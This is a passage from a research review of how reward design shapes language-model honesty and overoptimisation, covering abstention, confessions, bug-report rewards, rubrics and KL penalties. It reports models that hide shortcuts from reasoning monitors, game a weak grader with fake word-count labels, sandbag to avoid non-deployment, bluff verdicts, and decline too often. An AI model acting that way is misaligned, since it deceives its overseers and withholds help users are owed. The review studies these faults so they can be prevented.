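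These findings suggest why the original TruthRL experiment avoided a collapse. It used a penalty of 1, which GRPO doesn't distort in this way, and Che and colleagues think its training data may not have met the first condition. Llama 3.1 began with more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG with retrieved documents, whereas it began well below break-even on Natural Questions in the KARL experiment. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, reran the TruthRL reward on 656 CRAG questions with a batch size of 64, the same as in the KARL run that collapsed. They saw no collapse, so batch size alone is not the cause. Still, their run lasted only 20 steps, and no one has repeated the TruthRL and KARL experiments with only the training questions swapped.

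Che and colleagues' proposed fix is to stop rewarding abstention during training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward for this confidence is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, this reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, developers choose a threshold and withhold answers whose confidence falls below it.

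Rewarding only the confidence report would give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose it has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries its best and reports 30%, it earns 0.79 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%, it earns 1, even though the report is honest in both cases. Che and colleagues prove that adding more than one point for a correct answer removes this incentive at every level of confidence.

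When a correct answer earned two points, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 78–81% of questions at deployment, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But a small classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal state, and the team did not test confidence stated in words.

### How often leading models guess

Commercial models still differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models thousands of difficult factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

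wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The formula leaves out correct answers, so this doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers than Astra. If Astra was right on 65% of the questions, for instance, it was wrong on about 21%.

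A model can get a low rate by recognising which questions it can't answer, or simply by declining often. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, a model with only a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, so it must have declined most of the questions.

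The next table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026). The shares of wrong and unanswered questions follow from the definition above. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is an estimate based on its hallucination rate and overall score. The last two columns give the average score, multiplied by 100, with penalties of 1 and 9 points per wrong answer, respectively.

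| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | −91 |
| Always declines | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Opus has the most correct answers, Carbon does best when an error cancels out one correct answer, and Argon does best when errors are penalised heavily. At a penalty of 9, even the model that always declines beats Opus. Each ranking depends on how much a wrong answer matters, so none is the true ranking for honesty. A model developed only to minimise its hallucination rate could reach the lowest possible rate by declining every question.

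A model can guess less often without giving fewer correct answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. It revised the question set in October, so the September figures aren't comparable with later ones. These tests compare finished products, so they don't show which rewards or training data produced the differences.

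### Paying for disclosure

A penalty for false statements gives a model no reason to volunteer information. A developer worried about omissions, such as an unmentioned side effect or doubt, might therefore give the model a point for every true and relevant thing it discloses.

Suppose an answer makes k disclosures, all of them true. Each is worth 2.5 points to the reader on its own, but every pair of disclosures costs 1 point because they compete for the reader's attention. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the value to the reader is

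2.5k − k(k − 1)/2 = 3k − 0.5k²

| Disclosures (the reward) | Value to the reader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 10 | −20 |

The best answer makes three disclosures, and a fourth makes it less useful. With six, the reader is no better off than with none, and with ten the answer does harm, even though every statement in it is true. The reward still rises with each added disclosure, and better fact-checking would not change that.

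Suppose the number of disclosures per answer under the initial policy follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1. The optimal policy for the reward under a KL penalty is then also Poisson, with a higher average, and the expected value to the reader follows a curve like those in the reward-model experiments. The value peaks at 3.1, when the average is 2.5 and the KL divergence from the initial policy is 0.8 nats. It falls back to zero when the average is 5, at 4.0 nats, and reaches −25 when the average is 10, at 14 nats.

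Even a single disclosure could be harmful oversharing. A model that drafts a letter to an employer might mention the user's illness because it is true and explains an absence. A count of true disclosures would reward this, even though the user never wanted the employer to find out.

The evidence for all this is much thinner than the evidence for sycophancy, which includes training experiments and a model update that OpenAI had to withdraw. The experiments on abstention don't test disclosure, because they only grade short answers as correct, wrong or declined, so a needless caveat or a leaked private fact wouldn't affect the results. They do show that training can make a model too reluctant to answer, but that is a different fault from saying too much. Pan and colleagues, for example, used DPO to train a model to prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers on questions beyond its knowledge. On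 one set of questions its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with more than 87% for the other methods, because it declined too much.

To test this directly, researchers could reward a model for each true caveat or disclosure and ask readers to rate its answers throughout training. Until someone does this, oversharing remains a plausible prediction. The peak at three disclosures comes from numbers chosen for the example, not from measurements of readers.

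### Rewarding the look of honesty

Penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide them. If a developer deducts points whenever a model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. When the shortcut raises the reward for the answer, the model gets a higher total reward by hiding the shortcut than by giving it up.

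OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which a model loses nothing by admitting misconduct. A version of GPT-5 Thinking produces a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, which still depends on correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities.

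OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as reward hacking, ignoring instructions and making things up. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those without misbehaviour. If it misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it failed to confess in about 11% of those.

The most important experiment for overoptimisation deliberately used a weak grader. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader, a weaker OpenAI model, was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter from a chef, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real count was, and the grader often accepted the label. As training went on, the main answers scored higher with this grader but lower with a stronger one.

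The same weak model graded the confessions, so they could have deteriorated too, but they became more accurate. By the end, they reported nearly every failure to follow the word counts. In the chef example, the confession stated that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

### Why admitting it was easier

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model told the truth because this was the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding problem passes the tests only 10% of the time, while a trick that exploits the tests works 50% of the time. The trick is then the better choice for the main answer. In the confession, denying the trick might also fool the grader 50% of the time. But a model that knows what it did can point to the exact line of code, which even a weak grader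 can check. If the grader accepts that admission 90% of the time, confessing is the better choice.

The two rewards must be separate. With these numbers, cheating and admitting it earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 points on average, while cheating and denying it earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. If an admission cancelled the reward for the main answer, admitting it would earn only 0.9, less than denying it.

Confessions show that a reward for honesty alone need not produce bad answers, because the reward applies only to the confession. Users still get the main answer, which developers train on many qualities at once, and the confession doesn't need to be brief, tactful or pleasant. A long list of minor doubts would be a nuisance in an answer to a user but might be useful in a report for auditors.

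The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the experiment with the weak grader covered only one kind of task, in which failures are easy to point out. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data. Heavier training might produce false confessions that satisfy the grader. The main answers got worse, which shows that this grader had flaws to exploit.

### What confessions get wrong

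Confessions fail most often when the model doesn't realise it has made a mistake. If a model gives a false date that it believes is correct, it can honestly report that it followed the instruction to be accurate. OpenAI found that almost all the missed failures came from such errors or ambiguous instructions, not attempts to mislead. The reward therefore improves reports of misconduct the model can recognise, but doesn't help it report mistakes it lacks the knowledge to notice.

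The model also makes false confessions, reporting a failure when it did what the user asked. OpenAI attributes confession errors in general mostly to honest confusion. But if the grader accepted admissions too readily, a model could earn rewards by inventing faults. Barak and colleagues found little sign of this in a later training run. When the model hadn't misbehaved, it usually said so or didn't bring it up, and training changed this only slightly. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed to meet an objective, instead of saying it was unsure.

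The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model had information that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer wrongly. After training, its confessions on this test seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. Barak and colleagues consider these borderline cases. Still, for someone checking whether a model is safe to deploy, the motive is the most important part of the confession.

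A monitor can also detect misconduct by reading the model's written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests of how well a monitor can detect particular properties of a model's behaviour, a monitor given the confession often did worse than one given the reasoning, though adding confessions sometimes helped. Many of these tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which confessions are not designed to report. Confessions also have a fixed format, so a model may answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

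Confessions also depend on the model being able to see what it has done. Models are much worse at predicting what they would do from a description of a situation. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation between models' direct predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04, and on average they understated how often they would behave harmfully. Asking them which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. These models had no confession training, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, but it suggests that a model that accurately confesses what it has just done may still be poor at predicting what it will do next.

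## Rewarding rigour: false faults and pedantry

A rigorous author checks each step, supports claims with evidence and looks for mistakes. Developers can't directly measure how carefully a model has reasoned, so they reward things that careful reasoning usually produces. A model can produce all of them without reasoning any better.

| What the reward counts | How a model can earn it without better reasoning |
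|---|---|
| Faults found | Report many possible faults, including invented and trivial ones |
| Evidence cited | Mention sources or details that don't support the conclusion |
| Rubric items met | Mention every topic on the list, whether or not the claims are right |
| Steps checked | Repeat easy checks, or solve the same problem again another way |

Rewarding only rigour is likely to produce pedantry: raising faults, qualifications or checks that are false or too small to matter. False faults and trivial ones need different remedies. Checking again can show that a reported bug doesn't exist, but it gives no reason to leave out a real but trivial fault, such as a spelling mistake in a code comment.

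### Rewarding bug reports

In the clearest experiment on false faults, Bottman and Oblomkov (*Honesty Is a Race*, 2026) trained two small models to judge whether short Python programs were correct. Half the programs were reference solutions, and the other half were copies with one small change that made them fail. For example, one program computes the nth term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 1)d, and its buggy copy uses n − 2 instead. To report a bug, a model had to supply a counterexample, an input on which the program goes wrong. One counterexample for the buggy copy is a = 1, d = 2, n = 5, for which it returns 7 instead of 9.

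Because tests can show that a program is wrong but can't prove that it is right, the reward checks only bug reports. A bug report earns r if its counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't, while the verdict "correct" always earns b. On a buggy program, the model can therefore look for a counterexample and perhaps earn r, or bluff by answering "correct" and earn b.

If the model finds a working counterexample with probability p, looking for one earns pr on average, which beats bluffing when pr > b. One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning. With b = 0.3, r must be at least 0.41 for looking to beat bluffing.

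In practice r may need to be higher at first, because one network judges all the programs. Training the model to answer "correct" on correct programs also makes it more likely to give that answer on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the condition under which a GRPO update makes the model more likely to report bugs in buggy programs:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Suppose the model calls a particular program buggy with probability h. The expected push from that program is proportional to h(1 − h) times a difference in average reward, the reward for calling it buggy minus the reward for the other verdict. As in the analysis of abstention, h(1 − h) shrinks toward zero as the model settles on one verdict. The difference is pr − b on a buggy program and −b on a correct one, where no counterexample can work.

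Now add up h(1 − h) over the buggy programs and call the total W_t, and do the same for the correct programs to get W_o. Let s measure how strongly an update on a correct program changes the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. The model becomes more likely to report bugs when

W_t(p̃r − b) > s × W_o × b

Dividing by W_t × b gives the condition above, with κ = s × W_o / W_t. Its terms have these meanings:

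- p̃ is the chance of finding a working counterexample, averaged over buggy programs with more weight on those where the model is undecided.
- r/b is the reward for a working counterexample relative to the reward for an unchecked "correct".
- The 1 is the break-even point between looking for a counterexample and bluffing.
- κ is the pull from correct programs. It shrinks during training as the model settles on "correct" for those programs.

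For both code models, κ was large enough at the start to raise the required pr/b from 1 to about 2.1. When pr/b is between those values, the theory predicts that bug reports will first become rarer and then recover as κ falls.

### Too little reward and too much

The influence also runs the other way, since rewarding bug reports on buggy programs makes the model more willing to call correct programs buggy. Let s′ be the strength of this effect. It outweighs the reward for answering "correct" on correct programs when

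p̃r/b > 1 + W_o / (s′ × W_t)

Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements on the untrained models that this ceiling would be at a pr/b of about 2.15 to 2.2. The table shows how often each model gave the right verdict on held-out programs at the end of training. The other model is Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

| pr/b | Qwen, buggy programs | Qwen, correct programs | Phi, buggy programs | Phi, correct programs |
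|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Both models passed almost every program when the reward for bug reports was too small. When it was too large, they caught most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. Much of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy. With equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, the Qwen model was right 73% of the time before training and 69% at a ratio of 3, and Phi's accuracy didn't change.

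The model loses b each time it calls a correct program buggy, so these false bug reports are not reward hacking in the usual sense. A policy that maximised the reward would never make them. The habit spread from buggy programs, where reporting a bug often earned reward, and it may have been temporary. After 40 steps at a ratio of 3, the models called only 13% and 30% of correct programs correct, but by step 100 these figures had recovered to 45% and 52%. Each setting had only one run, and no ratio between 2 and 3 was tested, so the results are consistent with a ceiling near 2.2 but don't establish where it is.

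Another run removed all the correct programs from training. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model reported a bug in every held-out program within 30 steps, whether the program was buggy or correct, so counting only the bugs caught would have given it a perfect score.

### Why checking the counterexample matters

The paper's title refers to what happens when r is slightly too low. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this mainly with Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from given ones. The model had to say whether a statement followed from the rules. It could bluff by claiming without proof that the statement followed, or it could list everything that did follow to show that the statement didn't.

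At a ratio of 0.95, bluffing initially earned slightly more than honest attempts. In all four runs the share of honest verdicts fell, to as low as 6% in one of them, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The model's success rate at producing valid lists had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, so honest attempts eventually earned more than bluffs. In four control runs, honest attempts earned the same average reward at the start, but it was given at random, regardless of whether they were valid. All four ended with at most 1% honest verdicts. To recover, the model therefore has to improve before its honest attempts become too rare to reinforce.

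It follows that developers can start with a generous reward and cut it later. On a harder version of the task, the team first trained a model with rewards only for verified answers, then ran it three times at a lower ratio. Its share of honest verdicts was at least 67% at every test and ended at 78–82%, while models without that preparation ended at 20–47%. (These ratios use the success rate before any reinforcement learning.)

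The models that learned to bluff could still distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A simple classifier fitted to their internal activations before reinforcement learning still separated the two afterwards.

The break-even rule matched the results well. In seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. One of the seven used an abstention reward, for which the rule gives the familiar confidence threshold. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the team used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The standard version shifts the break-even point by an amount that depends on how many answers are in each group and how much the success rate varies between problems. For one Datalog model, the team calculates that the break-even point would move down to r = b.

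### Critics that report too much

Reviewers that write comments in ordinary language raise a harder problem, because no program can check whether a comment is worth reading. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model on the overall ratings and optimised CriticGPT against it with PPO.

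CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported many more nitpicks and nonexistent bugs than people did, although fewer than ChatGPT. Training had therefore reduced the problem, as expected, since raters were instructed to favour accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks.

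The trade-off came from the number of comments, because a longer list is more likely to include both the real bug and a spurious comment. If each comment has a 20% chance of being spurious, the chance that a critique contains at least one spurious comment is 36% with two comments and 67% with five.

McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search that generated 28 critiques of each program and selected the one with the highest value of

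reward model score + m × number of comments

The constant m is in effect a bonus for every fault reported. If a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.4, setting m to 0.1 gives totals of 1.2 and 0.9, so the search selects the short critique. Setting m to 0.3 gives 1.6 and 1.9, so it selects the long one. A larger m gave more comprehensive critiques with more spurious claims, and the team didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. When contractors edited the critic's drafts, the critiques stayed about as comprehensive and contained fewer spurious claims.

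This is some evidence of pedantry, but it's hard to say how much, because the reported rate combines nitpicks with invented bugs. Another test has the same limitation. The team ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second contractor without a critique did so in only 6%, so the critic was useful. The other 76% of its reports were apparently wrong or too minor to matter much, but the figures don't separate the two.

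OpenAI's later work treats trivial comments as a problem in their own right. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer trained as part of GPT-5-Codex, which can run code and read the whole repository. They wanted it to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

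Suppose a real bug report saves an hour, any report takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A report is then worth making if it is more than about 21% likely to be right. Reporting a typo might save only one minute, so after the five-minute check the reader loses four minutes even if the report is certain to be right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

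They accepted a somewhat lower chance of finding each bug to get fewer bad comments. In human evaluations, the specially trained reviewer's comments were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than those of GPT-5 given a default prompt and only the changed code. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, since authors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

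Trębacz and colleagues think over-sensitive checks are acceptable in a reward for code generation, where missing a bug is worse than a false alarm. But they warn that a model over-optimised against such checks may become too cautious. They therefore make it a separate task to train the reviewer that people use.

Models that review mathematical proofs can also invent faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier trained to match experts' scores for proofs. Given a flawed proof, the verifier could earn the full reward by predicting the right score while listing faults that didn't exist. A second model, trained as a meta-verifier, therefore checks that the reported faults exist and that they justify the score. The second check also discourages reporting trivial faults, because a misplaced comma doesn't justify a low score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly uses a meta-verifier as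 the reward for training proof verifiers, and instructs the meta-verifier to check for false positives.

### Evidence that only has to match a list

Rewarding a model for citing evidence can fail if the scorer looks only for certain words. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images and to refuse unsafe requests. Their basic reward depended on whether the model answered or refused appropriately and how many words it shared with a reference answer. A second version added a bonus for mentioning things visible in the image:

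0.75 × √(share of listed items mentioned)

Each image had a list averaging about 19 items. Mentioning five of 19 scores 0.38, while mentioning all of them scores 0.75. If each extra item takes one word, the length penalty is only 0.14, so naming everything in the picture raises the reward even if most of it is irrelevant. The reward also penalised unsupported details, based on the share of words found in neither the reference answer nor the list, and adding listed items reduces that share.

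With the bonus, the rate of reward hacking rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at all four model sizes. In the smallest model, the rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. In a separate experiment on questions about charts, a large vision-language model judged whether the image supported the answer, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that rewarding evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable.

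That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment gives it limited support. The main test had 320 questions, so a rise of 2.2 points is about seven answers. The chart experiment also changed both the task and the verifier. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to models inserting visual details without using them in their reasoning. However, the judge that measured hacking was instructed to look mainly for needless refusals and generic or irrelevant answers, so the rise doesn't directly show that models inserted more details. Any such details would mostly be padding rather than pedantry.

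### Rubrics that reward completeness

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often written for a single prompt. A language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In ordinary rubric training, several of the judge's biases can act at once, which makes it hard to trace a bad habit to its cause. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built an environment in which they give the judge known biases and observe when the reward diverges from real quality.

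*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of ordinary rubrics. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers but were not used in training.

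With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. The team measured what share of the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, were rejected by the whole panel. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements or that only touched on the right topic.

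These medical runs also produced a curve like those in Gao et al. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

Even accurate grading didn't make the answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the change on each quality, rated from 1 to 7.

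| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Criteria that required an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required claims to be correct, or something to be absent, carried only 8.6%. Listing what a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong, misleading or bloated. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains something" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met in the other group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became much longer and contained more incorrect claims.

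This is strong evidence of padding and of new factual errors. Some of the padding may have been pedantic, since adding standard disclaimers is an easy way to meet some criteria, but the ratings don't distinguish needless qualifications from other extra text. The explanation based on the rubrics' weights rests only on a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the weights and train again. They also had only one run per setting, and language models made all the comparisons of overall quality.

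### Correct answers that are hard to check

A reward can also measure correctness almost perfectly and still make the reasoning less useful to readers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems and rewarded only a correct final answer (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, and the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct. Accuracy dropped sharply only when the solutions reached the length limit.

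Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems it couldn't solve reliably. OpenAI reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

Solving a problem twice can be good practice, and it may have helped the model find the right answer, but the extra solutions give a reader with little time more to check. Of these findings, this one comes closest to pedantry in the form of needless checks. However, the reward didn't depend on the number of checks, and the team measured how well people could judge the solutions, not how many steps were redundant. The unintelligible solutions are better described as illegible than as pedantic.

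Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller verifier would rate highly. In a "helpful" role, the model earned more reward when a highly rated solution was correct, and in a "sneaky" role, when it was wrong. The team used the sneaky solutions to train the next verifier to recognise such mistakes. After several rounds, the model was much more accurate than before reinforcement learning, and the contractors could judge its helpful solutions about as well as those it wrote before that training. It was still less accurate than the model rewarded for correctness alone, a loss the team calls a "legibility tax".

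*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid the legibility tax by training two models. Developers first train a solver only for correctness, then train a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model can check them.

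## Limiting the optimisation and strengthening the reward model

Developers can limit overoptimisation by keeping the policy closer to its starting point or by using a reward model with fewer flaws to exploit. Both approaches have worked in experiments with synthetic gold rewards. In practice, developers have no gold reward, so it is hard to tell how strong either measure needs to be or when to stop training.

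### KL penalties and early stopping

With a KL penalty of strength λ, training settles where any further gain in proxy reward would cost more than it adds. Proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL distance. If the proxy reward is a × d, the policy maximises ad − λd² and ends at

d = a / 2λ

The choice of λ therefore determines where training ends. The table uses a = 2 and the earlier example of the reinforcement-learning formula, with α = 1 and β = 0.4.

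| Penalty λ | Final d | KL distance (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 2.3 | 5 | 1.53 |
| 0.22 | 4.5 | 21 | 1.79 |
| 0.11 | 9.1 | 83 | 1.06 |

A penalty of 0.22 stops the policy almost exactly at the peak gold reward. Doubling the penalty loses 15% of that peak reward, and halving it loses 41%.

This calculation assumes that the penalty affects only the KL distance at which training ends, which is what Gao and colleagues observed. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using penalties of several strengths. A penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would. At a given KL distance, penalised policies had higher proxy rewards but no measurable advantage in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The team warns that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the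 settings developers choose before training.

PPO's limit on the size of each update also complicates the comparison. It slows the drift from the initial policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained. This indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

Early stopping saves compute, but it can't produce a better policy than the one training reaches when true reward peaks. A KL limit also offers little protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

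### Evidence that a penalty does more than stop early

Lambert disagrees with Gao and colleagues. His textbook states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance, although training may take more steps to reach that distance.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preference labels, then compared the models' answers with reference answers. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won.

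| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Runs without a KL penalty scored four to nine points lower than runs with one, even though they were stopped early. This suggests that the penalty does more than stop training early. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because the team tried several strengths of it and kept the best. It also measures final quality rather than gold reward at a fixed KL distance.

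Another of their experiments tests the claim about fixed distances more directly. The penalty measures distance from a reference policy, and in a method called reference resets, the developer periodically replaces that reference with the current policy. In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. The ideal policy under a penalty of λ is proportional to π₀e^(r/λ). If that policy becomes the reference, the next ideal policy is proportional to π₀e^(2r/λ), which is the solution for a penalty of λ/2. After i rounds, the result is the same as for a single penalty of λ/i.

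Resets did better than any fixed penalty the team tried on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts. The gold model scored the summaries from resets above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the fixed penalty. The gold reward therefore depended on how the policy was trained as well as how far it moved. But on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets did no better than the fixed penalty (82.0% against 82.5%).

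Ackermann and colleagues think resets help by steering training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward. For example, a judge might accept a wrong solution because of odd formatting, but reject it if the formatting changed slightly. Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises how steeply the reward changes with the policy's parameters. It gave the best results in the table without any KL penalty.

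The difference was largest when a small language model judged solutions to school maths problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 37.5% of the problems before training. This fell to 1.9% after training without regularisation, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. A smaller policy trained without regularisation learned to get undeserved high scores from the same judge by adding surplus brackets and HTML tags.

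When a rule-based checker replaced the judge, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. A penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones, so it does more harm when the reward is accurate. Gradient regularisation, by contrast, could steer training towards a class of similar answers that the reward model consistently overrates, because the reward is flat across that class.

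### Fresh labels

Restraining the policy leaves the reward model's errors in place. Developers can correct some of them by collecting new comparisons between the current policy's answers and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round then adds

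(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

and all k rounds together add

d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds increases the gold reward by βd log k over a single round of the same total length. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, the gold reward is 1.79 with one round, 3.0 with two and 4.3 with four.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. The α term doesn't change, so fresh labels don't reduce the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to ordinary noise. They also note that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the formula fails at very short distances.

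The assumptions are also optimistic because they imply that a developer could run each round to its own peak and that ten rounds would bring ten times the improvement of one.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

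The best procedure pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its initial version each time. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive. Part of this improvement came from four times as much data, although under Aouad and colleagues' budget rule that increase would justify only about 1.4 extra nats. Reward models trained on only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so the new answers helped independently of the increase in data.

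Gao and colleagues' formula describes a different procedure, in which each round continues from the previous policy. This procedure did worst in Wolf and colleagues' tests. Once a policy had overoptimised, new reward models usually failed to repair it, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Restarting avoids this problem but loses any useful progress the policy had made.

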